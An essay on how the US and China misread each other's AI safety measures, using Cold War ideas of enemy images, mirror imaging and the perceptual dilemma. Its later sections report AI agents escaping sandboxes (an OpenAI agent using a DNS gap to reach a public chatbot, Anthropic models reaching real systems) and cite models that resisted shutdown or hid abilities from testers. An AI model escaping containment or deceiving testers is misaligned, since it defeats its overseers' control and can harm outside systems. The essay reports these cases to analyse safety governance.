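Chinese companies face a security review before they launch a public AI service. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes an extensive system of assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight, of which this review is only one part. Carr complains of a "China-shaped hole" in the American discussion, which treats China as the last and most difficult country to bring into a system that others have yet to build.

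Some prominent Americans have argued as if China's AI rules did not exist. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, his adviser David Sacks approved, saying that the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China had been reviewing generative AI services before release since 2023. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A campaign against it warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

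OpenAI came closer to an explanation in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, where it contrasted American AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". It was not discussing the release rules in particular, but anyone who considers Chinese AI authoritarian by definition will see a Chinese government review as further evidence of authoritarianism and is unlikely to see it as caution.

An American who calls the review censorship is right about much of it. The 2023 rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the first risk on Minister Chen Yixin's list was political rumor. But a reviewer who checks a chatbot for forbidden opinions can also check whether it gives instructions for making a weapon. Whether Chinese reviewers do so is a question of fact, and calling the review censorship doesn't answer it.

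**Chinese scientists' calls for joint regulation.** In 2026 two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel at the Capitol, where Sanders called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Their appearance made Chinese caution visible to Americans, though it was advocacy rather than a safety measure in the strict sense. Conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated push to persuade Americans to stop building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

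Kelly explains the visit as trickery. There is some reason to suspect this, because China would gain if the United States stopped building data centers and China did not. But Chinese scientists who were truly afraid of losing control of AI would also go to Washington and ask for joint rules, so the visit is poor evidence for either view. What Chinese officials tell a Chinese audience is more useful, because those statements aren't aimed at persuading American lawmakers. China's internet authority has since named loss of control as a core risk in guidance to Chinese industry. Kelly's group also had an interest in the matter, as it had been running advertisements against AI regulation in the United States.

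Bessent defined safety as American leadership rather than questioning whether the scientists meant what they said. By that definition, a Chinese proposal can't be a safety proposal. But he later suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, so his public remarks are a poor guide to what he would accept.

**American safety tests and outside audits.** American AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and some have asked for more testing and for independent auditors. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can absorb the cost of tests, audits and compliance, while newer and smaller ones would struggle. Liu thought the effect would be "to slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were turning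 a temporary technical advantage into lasting barriers.

Economists call this regulatory capture, and the newspaper cited the Nobel laureate George Stigler's work on it. It could also quote Sacks, an American by then out of the White House, who had called the companies' slowdown proposal "a regulatory capture." So people can have this suspicion without an enemy image, even about companies in their own country. It also has some basis, since fixed costs do burden small firms more than large ones.

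But the history of SB 1047 counts against the stronger version of the claim. If safety tests mainly protected the leaders from competition, large technology companies and their investors should have welcomed a law requiring the tests. Instead, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website opposing the bill, and Meta later funded advertisements about losing America's edge to China. Some firms may want such rules for selfish reasons and others for honest ones. The capture theory explains the first group, but it does little to explain why a company would run an expensive test on its own models when no law requires it.

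The safety argument for closed American models, and for limits on who may use them, is that a company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which it can't do once people have their own copies. The Chinese explanation is that American firms want to protect a monopoly. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that China's downloadable models were challenging a "technological and price monopoly" that a few American firms had long held.

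Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this point far more strongly in a blog post that spread widely in September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post at length. Liu feared a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a small minority and leave everyone else with weak versions. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He saw giving powerful AI away cheaply as the precaution against that future.

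The monopoly explanation has considerable support here. These companies make their money from closed models. As ABC News noted, Anthropic and OpenAI also want to protect America's lead, which their limits on Chinese users help to do. But an outsider can't conclude that a measure has no safety purpose just because it is profitable. A company may lock its laboratory both to prevent theft and to contain something dangerous. Liu disagrees with the American companies partly about what their motives are and partly about whether misuse by many people is a worse danger than control by a few.

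### Telling an enemy image from a sound inference

All four explanations were at least partly true, so it is hard to conclude that people held an enemy image merely because they doubted a rival's safety measure. Jervis warned against that inference, arguing that it is not necessarily irrational to fit new information to existing beliefs. In a well-known experiment, people took longer to recognize playing cards with the colors reversed, and at first often mistook them for normal ones. They made this mistake because they expected normal cards, an expectation that had been reliable all their lives.

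Jervis considers people irrational when they are influenced by pressures they would not accept as legitimate if they were aware of them. One such pressure is what the psychologists Robert Abelson and Milton Rosenberg called "psycho-logic", the wish to see all good things on one side and all bad things on the other. Analysts who see safety as good and the rival as bad are uncomfortable with the rival's safety measure until they decide it has another purpose, though few would defend that reasoning if they saw it written down.

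Since nobody can observe the pressure directly, it helps to look at what an analyst would have concluded from the opposite act. Bayes' rule sets a limit here. Suppose an analyst puts a probability of 0.6 on a rival being hostile. The analyst thinks that a hostile rival would call for a slowdown half of the time, as a trick, and a peaceful one a quarter of the time. After a call for a slowdown, the probability of hostility becomes

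(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.75

The analyst is now more suspicious, and quite properly so given those assumptions. But the same assumptions mean that a rival who refuses to slow down is more likely to be peaceful than the analyst had thought:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.50

An analyst may also decide that the two kinds of rival are equally likely to call for a slowdown. Neither a call nor a refusal should then change the estimate. The analyst can't coherently grow more suspicious both when the rival calls for a slowdown and when it refuses.

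Some Chinese experts came close to doing that in September 2026. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported the experts' view that both positions shared the underlying logic of containing China. They had a point, because both men did say that they wanted to stay ahead of China. The experts were being consistent if they meant only that they had learned nothing new from the dispute about American attitudes to China, but not if they took each position as further proof of containment. They also passed over the subject of the dispute, though whether American laboratories slow down matters to China if one of them might lose control of its AI.

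Zhang, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks this is a common failing among political analysts in Beijing. They read the same posts and papers as Americans, but look for a coordinated plot against China and so miss both the sincere beliefs and the disagreements behind American policy. She once explained to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes in democracy and believes AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Amodei's sincerity would not make the policy any better for China, but it would mean that his fear of AI might be sincere too.

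Analysts can also protect themselves by stating in advance what would change their minds. The *Global Times* reporters partly did this. They wrote that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly, and that Anthropic was still signing enormous contracts for computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair test, and by their account Anthropic was failing it. But in the same article, Zhang Xiaorong suggested that talk of a slowdown would let the company present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership". If Anthropic did slow down, readers would already have an explanation, the same one Dulles gave for the Soviet troop cut.

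Oskamp's experiment suggests that analysts can also check their judgment by changing the name of the country. An American who calls China's pre-release review censorship could ask which parts of it would look sensible in a California law. A Chinese analyst who sees American audits as a barrier to competition could ask whether China's registration rules are one too, since they also cost small companies more than large ones. If the judgment changes with the country, the analyst should be able to give a reason, such as the political content of the Chinese review or the American companies' own remarks about keeping their lead. The details of a measure can also help show its purpose. Questions about weapons or about AI agents that ignore instructions would suggest that a review is also about safety, since one that exists only to censor would consist of political questions.

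An enemy image can begin with a sound inference. According to Zhang, Chinese engineers used to think that they and their American counterparts wanted much the same things, but they changed their minds as they read some Americans' own accounts of fighting a new Cold War. That change was reasonable, but some of the engineers have since gone further and concluded that American companies are motivated only by hostility to China, which does not account for the safety work those companies do.

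When a state uses harsh language, it also undercuts the people in the rival country whose caution it fails to credit. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for anyone in China arguing for safety guardrails.

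## Mirror images and mirror imaging: two opposite errors about a rival's aims

Two rivals can hold almost the same enemy image of each other. The best-known account comes from Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking psychologist at Cornell who traveled through the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and started conversations with people in public places. In a 1961 article, he reported that they saw the United States as the aggressor and told him that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most Americans did not really support that government, that nobody could trust its word, and that its policy bordered on madness. Bronfenbrenner had heard Americans say all of this about the Soviet Union, and he called the two pictures a mirror image.

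He also noticed how Americans explained harmless Soviet things. When he talked about the Soviet Union to a class of American children, one asked why the Russians had trees along the road, and he put the question to the class. One child said the trees stopped people from seeing beyond the road. Another said that planting them made work for prisoners. The children said the trees along American roads were for shade and to keep the dust down. Bronfenbrenner told the story in the *Saturday Review* in 1963, and Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints it.

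The conversations are weak evidence about Soviet opinion. Bronfenbrenner was one visitor talking to whoever was willing, and Soviet citizens had good reason to repeat the official line to a foreigner. He had no matching American interviews, so he compared what he heard with his general sense of American opinion. He could show that some Soviet citizens held a picture much like the American one, but not how many.

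Frei (1986) made a more systematic comparison in *Perceived Images*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, using one checklist to examine official American and Soviet documents from the previous five years and interviewing officials in Washington and Moscow. The institute's director wrote in the foreword that the results showed a "confrontation of irreconcilable views". Frei cautioned that such documents record declared policy, and that governments have more room to cooperate in practice than their statements suggest.

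Some of the Soviet fear was certainly real. American Heritage's *cold war through looking glass* includes a Soviet recollection that people there took Dwight Eisenhower's election to mean the United States had decided to fight, since why else would it need a general? Stalin was so afraid of war that he ordered 10,000 bombers for airfields on the Arctic ice, closer to American territory. His generals knew the plan was impractical but did not dare tell him. An army of 100,000 men did live in tents on the tundra, to resist an invasion from Alaska. An American who had learned of the bombers would hardly have guessed that Stalin ordered them out of fear.

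A mirror image doesn't prove that both sides are wrong. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed that people in any conflict see their enemy as warlike, cruel and treacherous, and that this view was accurate for societies that glorified conquest, such as Nazi Germany. Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, also argued that the image can become accurate, because each side grows more warlike and treacherous as it tries to resist the other.

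Frank also found a hopeful example in American opinion of China. In 1976 about 75 percent of Americans saw China as a hostile power, and by 1982 the same share saw it as a friendly power or close ally. Frank pointed out that its leaders were still atheists who had treated their own people as ruthlessly as Soviet leaders had. China did change a good deal in those six years, so the polls don't show that the earlier picture was an illusion. But American opinion changed much more than China's system of government did.

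### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous explained how mutual suspicion could keep an arms race going between two countries that would both rather stop. Most theorists had modeled the nuclear arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argued that the superpowers' preferences had resembled this for much of the Cold War, but that a "perceptual dilemma" had since become the better model. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides most want mutual disarmament and most fear disarming alone, but each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed.

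The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Plous's definition specifies each side's actual best and worst outcomes, and the outcome it thinks its rival likes best. The other ranks follow the usual assumptions about arms races.

| Outcome for a state | What the state really wants | What its rival thinks it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and the rival disarms | 3 | 4 |
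| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It disarms and the rival arms | 1 | 1 |

Leaders who believe the right-hand column expect their rival to arm no matter what they do. If they disarm, the rival gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If they arm, the rival gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming. So they arm too, because 2 is better than 1. The other side's leaders reason the same way, and both countries end up with their second-worst outcome when they could have had their best. Neither side discovers its mistake, because each sees its rival arm as it predicted.

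The leaders don't have to be certain. Suppose the ranks measure how much each outcome is worth, and let q be the probability that the rival disarms. Disarming is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q) on average, and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Disarming is better only if q is above one half. If disarming alone would be a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 1, q has to be above 12/13, or about 0.92. Leaders who thought their rival was 90 percent likely to disarm would still arm.

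Plous first presented survey data for this model in 1985. For the 1993 article, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. This evidence is indirect because the legislators could only report how the superpowers looked from two countries friendly to the United States. When other researchers questioned Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, the answers fitted a Prisoner's Dilemma more often than a perceptual one, and many respondents saw both superpowers as aggressive. Surveying the leaders themselves has a different problem, since few politicians would tell a researcher that they would most like their own country to arm while its rival disarms.

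The distinction does seem to affect behavior. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) describes an experiment in which people played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. Those who faced a strategy that matched their moves from the start stayed competitive in both games. When the strategy began with unconditional cooperation and only then started matching, people cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This makes sense because a friendly opening can correct a false belief about what the other side wants, and players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have no such false belief.

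### Has anyone measured this for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable table for AI, though surveys have asked related questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely an AI arms race was to lead to direct military conflict between the United States and China, and how serious such a conflict would be. It also asked about the impact of "losing an AI race", giving the example of authoritarian governments building radically advanced AI first. The answers don't show whether people would prefer both countries to slow down, or what they think the other country would prefer.

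A proper measurement would require asking officials in both countries to rank four outcomes: both slow down, only the rival does, only their own country does, or neither does. The officials would also have to guess the other side's ranking. Without those guesses, public statements are very hard to interpret. When President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he would probably have said much the same thing whether he wanted an American lead above all or preferred a joint slowdown but assumed that China would cheat.

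In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years of experience in China, argues that American strategists assume a Prisoner's Dilemma when much of the contest is closer to a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. The middle column of the table shows a Stag Hunt's preferences, with cooperation best for each side as long as the other cooperates too. But Graylin doesn't measure what either government wants, and concedes that the national security part of the contest may be a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison is also loose where Graylin describes America's pursuit of superintelligence as hunting the stag alone, because the stag represents something neither side can get by itself, and that wouldn't describe superintelligence if one country could build it alone.

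The best partial evidence about the Chinese side is Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. Zeng collected all 140 articles in China's largest academic database whose titles contain both "intelligent" and "military". They were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Most of the authors were military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count the words.

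Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they mentioned it more often than all other countries combined. Their tone mixed admiration with alarm. Interest rose after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping ahead of rivals through new technology in late 2014, and again in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, "because war may not give you time". Several authors thought China was already behind. Zeng found that they wanted to narrow the gap with the United States and said little about overtaking it, although many Americans were saying then that China had already won.

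These articles match parts of the perceptual dilemma. Their authors clearly dread being the weaker side, and one wrote that "being backward means being under the control of others". They also believe Washington wants to be ahead. The same author described the Third Offset as an attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents. But the articles don't establish that Chinese strategists would prefer mutual restraint, because a state that wants to catch up may or may not stop once it has.

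The sample has other limits. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and only a few of the articles urged caution. Zeng used only open sources, which do not give the armed forces' official position. The articles also end in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

### Assuming that the rival wants what we want

Mirror imaging could resolve a perceptual dilemma. If two governments both preferred mutual disarmament and each assumed the other did too, both could disarm. Their assumptions would be right, even if only by luck. Mirror imaging does harm when the two sides want different things.

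Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, described the error of mirror imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts never know everything they need to about how a foreign government thinks, so they fill the gaps by asking what their own country would do in its place. In 1977, for example, American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it because they saw no enemy South Africa could use a nuclear weapon against. South Africa later built several nuclear weapons. Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into a foreign government may have no better method than mirror imaging, but thought nobody should put much confidence in the result.

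People of any political outlook can mistakenly assume that a rival resembles their own country, though hawks and doves expect it to share different traits. During the Cold War, conservatives often accused liberals of this mistake. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Baroch (1982) dismissed as illusions both the hope that the Soviet and American systems would converge and the détente of the 1970s. With AI, critics more often accuse hawks, and Abbe (2026) warns American officials in general against mirror imaging China.

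### Is China racing to AGI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* checked the commission's report for evidence of this. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it.

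The report noted that China's leaders had long wanted to lead the world in AI. But the government's 2017 plan, which set that goal for 2030, described it in terms of industry, research and economic growth. It called for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, a large industry but not one that had transformed the world. Obsolete argued only that the commission had not shown that China was racing, and did not claim that it wasn't.

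The report doesn't explain how the commissioners reached their view. They may have been mirror imaging, since American companies were openly racing to AGI. But they may instead have had an enemy image of China, or wanted a large American program and found China a useful argument for it.

Some evidence from China also pointed the other way. The physicist Steve Hsu, whom the writer Gwern calls a longtime China hawk, talked to investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. According to a comment by Gwern that Obsolete reprinted, Hsu came back with the impression that no one was interested in an AI arms race, and that people were quietly confident China could let Americans build AGI first, copy them within a few years and make more money from it. The following September, The Wire China published an article headlined *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies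 are*.

China has since deployed AI widely. Graylin reports more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Chinese share of 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Brookings notes that the government has helped with programs such as "AI + Manufacturing". Beijing also seems to have strictly limited chip imports. When Graylin wrote in spring 2026, China had apparently not bought any of the Nvidia H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything would probably have wanted those chips, whereas one that expected a long race and wanted its own chip industry by the end might have refused them.

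By 2026 there was also much more evidence on the other side. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points to the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which includes an instruction to "explore pathways" toward AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 it could safely be read that way. But the new plan mentions general-purpose models separately, so AGI presumably means something else there. In April 2025 a professor had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, with Xi Jinping in the chair. The professor thinks of AGI as a machine that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

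Chinese laboratories are further along than the government in pursuing AGI. Qian finds that DeepSeek, which Western observers used to name as the one Chinese company serious about AGI, shares that goal with other companies and prominent scientists. Many of them expect to reach it by a different route from the Americans. The leading American laboratories are counting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research for the next generation of AI. Many Chinese researchers think that human-level intelligence also needs a body. In their version, a model controls a robot and improves itself by learning from the results of the robot's actions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that a model trained only on existing data will always be limited by what people have already expressed.

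Some of this talk is surely promotion. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, described such a loop shortly before his company went public. A theory in which robots matter more than computing power also suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian thinks convenience and sincere belief have probably both shaped this theory, as well as the American one, which suits a country with plenty of chips.

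Chinese laboratories are also working on the American kind of self-improvement, though they rarely call it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. It found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", but Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating software work is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI.

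An American analyst who searched Chinese speeches and policy documents for Silicon Valley's terms would therefore have missed some of the most relevant work. This too is mirror imaging, because the analyst assumes that people building the same technology as American laboratories would describe it the same way. Mirror imaging can thus lead analysts to overlook evidence of a race as well as to see a race without evidence.

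The answer depends partly on whether "China" means its companies or its government. There is now good evidence that its leading companies are working toward AGI, but not that Beijing has organized a national race to get there first. The Five-Year Plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and officials still give priority to using AI in the economy. Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced. Helberg's claim looks better now than it did in 2024, but the supporting evidence came later and mostly concerns companies.

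### The German bomb

The commission chose an awkward precedent. Most of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts that his armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists in the German program thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons.

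This was only partly mirror imaging. The scientists had real evidence, since Germany had excellent physicists and a bomb program. But they wrongly assumed that the German government would make the choice they wanted their own to make. The United States was rich enough to spend 0.4 percent of its national output on its own bomb project in 1944 while fighting a world war, whereas Germany was short of nearly everything. The Bulletin nevertheless judges that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. If they had waited for proof and been wrong, Hitler might have had the bomb.

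The Manhattan Project kept going after its original reason had disappeared. Gwern argues that its leaders should have asked what they would do with the bomb once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival program. The project also helped create a real competitor, because Soviet spies stole its secrets, which let the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner. Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

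The comparison with AI has limits. Chinese laboratories are building advanced AI, and Graylin puts them only two or three months behind the American frontier. Outsiders can also download many of their models and test them, which nobody could do with the German program. But testing what the models can do doesn't show what the Chinese government has decided, which is the point in dispute. The scientists misjudged the same thing about Germany. This matters for policy because *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the case for an American superintelligence project depends on the assumption that America's adversaries are racing to build superintelligence too. It adds that they might keep pace with such a project by stealing its results.

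### Our goal without our scruples

A mirror image exaggerates the differences between two rivals, and mirror imaging hides them. The two errors often don't cancel out, because people apply them to different questions. They infer the rival's goal from their own and its character from their picture of an enemy, so they imagine a rival that wants exactly what they want but has none of the scruples that hold them back.

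Suppose the evidence justifies a 0.5 probability that Beijing is committed to reaching AGI first, and a 0.5 probability that, if so, it would let its laboratories skip safety work that American ones would do. The probability that China is a reckless racer is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without learning anything new about China, an American official might raise the first figure to 0.9 because of mirror imaging and the second to 0.9 because of an enemy image. The probability of a reckless racer would then be 0.81, more than three times as high.

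Chinese observers can also combine the two errors. Analysts in Beijing who look for a coordinated plot behind American AI policy may be assuming that Washington directs American companies the way Beijing can direct Chinese ones. If they also assume that American talk of safety is insincere, they will mistake a company's warning about its own technology for part of a government plan.

Either side could notice an inconsistency here. An American may believe that Chinese engineers must want AGI because American engineers do. But many of the Americans building AGI are also afraid of losing control of it, and some have asked for a slowdown. By the same reasoning, a good number of Chinese engineers should fear losing control of it too.

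## Why a state's safety measures are hard for its rival to see

Officials mostly can't see what a rival's engineers do about the dangers they fear, so they have to guess what those fears are. Companies announce what a new model can do, publish its test scores and sell it, so a rival learns of a new capability quickly and from several sources. Safety work rarely gives an outsider anything to buy or test, and an accident that engineers prevent leaves no trace outside the company.

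Suppose AI agents in one laboratory attempt something dangerous 100 times in a year, and monitoring stops 95 of the attempts. In a second laboratory, agents make ten such attempts and monitoring stops five. Engineers with access to both sets of records would know that monitoring stops 95 percent of attempts in the first laboratory and half in the second. Outsiders who hear only about the attempts that succeeded would count five at each.

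| | What the developer knows | What a rival can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results, including those for unreleased models | Published scores, advertising and its own tests of released models |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods and results | Whatever the company publishes |
| Monitoring of agents inside the company | Every alarm | Nothing, unless the company reports it |
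| Protection against theft | The defenses and known break-ins | Very little |
| A halted training run | When and why it stopped | Perhaps that a product is late |
| A prevented accident | What nearly happened | Nothing |
| An accident that affects outsiders | What happened, if monitoring caught it | The damage, if the victims notice it |

Officials don't automatically know what their own country's companies know, so they may also be taking their own side's caution partly on trust. But they can ask the companies, and they hear from people who work there.

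In the collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. A rival's carefulness may be harder to judge than its capabilities or intentions. Anyone can test a released model, and governments describe their intentions, honestly or not, but few people outside a laboratory see its alarm log.

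### Work inside companies

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI was practicing search tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. It found a gap in the sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. People stepped in three minutes later and ended the training run after two and a half hours.

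OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until October 1, but did not announce the pause until September 25. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT kept working normally, so for five days outsiders had almost nothing to notice. A Chinese laboratory could also have halted a run that month without anyone abroad finding out. No public record shows that one did, but there would probably be no record even if one had.

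Even the victims of an accident may not notice it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three in which its models had escaped a badly configured test environment and reached real systems. According to Beijing Business Today, two affected companies were unaware of this until Anthropic told them.

Chinese developers also have to satisfy regulators, whereas an American company that wants credit for a safety measure usually publishes it. Companies that break China's rules can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Because regulators review Chinese AI services before launch, they hold safety records that American readers never see.

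Those records may contain little about losing control of AI. According to the institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced models as of June 2026. An American who assumed that Chinese companies were quietly taking all the safety measures American companies publish would also be guessing.

### Secrecy that protects models from theft

A developer with a dangerous model has to keep others from stealing its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. Explaining its defenses in detail would help thieves. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. The most prominent public comparison therefore leaves out an important group of safety measures, whichever country is ahead in it.

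Some measures against loss of control also look like secrecy. In October 2026, OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It made this decision after a series of incidents, to contain its models. A company worried about Chinese spies might also cut off internet access, and an observer in Beijing could not tell the reason from the disconnection alone.

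Inspectors could settle such questions, but they would need extensive access. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that verifying limits on either would require looking into a state's military and economic secrets. Checking a laboratory's safety work raises the same difficulty, since the people who monitor a model's training can see how the company trains it.

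### Documents in another language and an unfamiliar place

China's best-known statement on these risks is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three editions. The first, in September 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces these changes. It also describes May 2026 guidelines that tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior.

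TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. This edition adds a warning about recursive self-improvement and raises the possibility that the technology's speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. It also lists models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments.

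The framework is only guidance, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said its second edition could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. An American who dismisses it because it isn't law may miss what Chinese regulators will ask for next.

Many Chinese safety documents reach English readers late, if at all. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates some of them for ChinAI, a newsletter he describes as "(sometimes) weekly". He chose one safety report, published by a Chinese research institute in November 2025, because his subscribers voted for it, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most Americans interested in the subject would probably not have read the report if subscribers had voted for something else.

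Even when a safety measure is available in English, people have to know where to look. TC260 printed its new framework in Chinese and English in the same document. When it published a report on AI agents that included limits on their autonomy and ways to intervene, the news reached English readers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, where it shared a headline with companion chatbots. That article appeared in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety work closely. The newsletter's contents list for September and October 2026 includes a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, and limits on the ability of Kimi, Moonshot's model, to carry out cyberattacks. An American official who read only the general press could easily have missed all three.

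A more diligent reader would have found reasons for concern as well as reassurance. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of advanced models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Another issue of AI Safety in China covered a state-affiliated research institute that accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered an escape unlikely soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that technical research on the safety of the most advanced AI is newer in China than in the United States. Some of the safety measures that Americans can't find in China probably don't exist.

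The vocabulary adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which is why Ding writes "AI Safety/Security". A document about *anquan* may cover runaway AI, data leaks and forbidden political speech together. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes an analyst who found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. It objects, however, that important parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies." A Chinese developer could share the consensus on safeguards and also apply those parts of the state's idea.

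Official talks could have made each side's safety measures easier to see, but they seem to have done little. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that during the Biden administration Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI and used the meetings mainly to learn about the United States. If so, nobody at those meetings could answer American questions about Chinese monitoring or testing.

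The language barrier is lower for Chinese specialists, who commonly read English. Five American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. But a Chinese specialist who reads these frameworks will also see their weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that few of the frameworks' danger thresholds are numerical, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and that all of these companies except xAI have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Chinese companies have weakened or dropped fewer published promises, partly because they made fewer in the first place.

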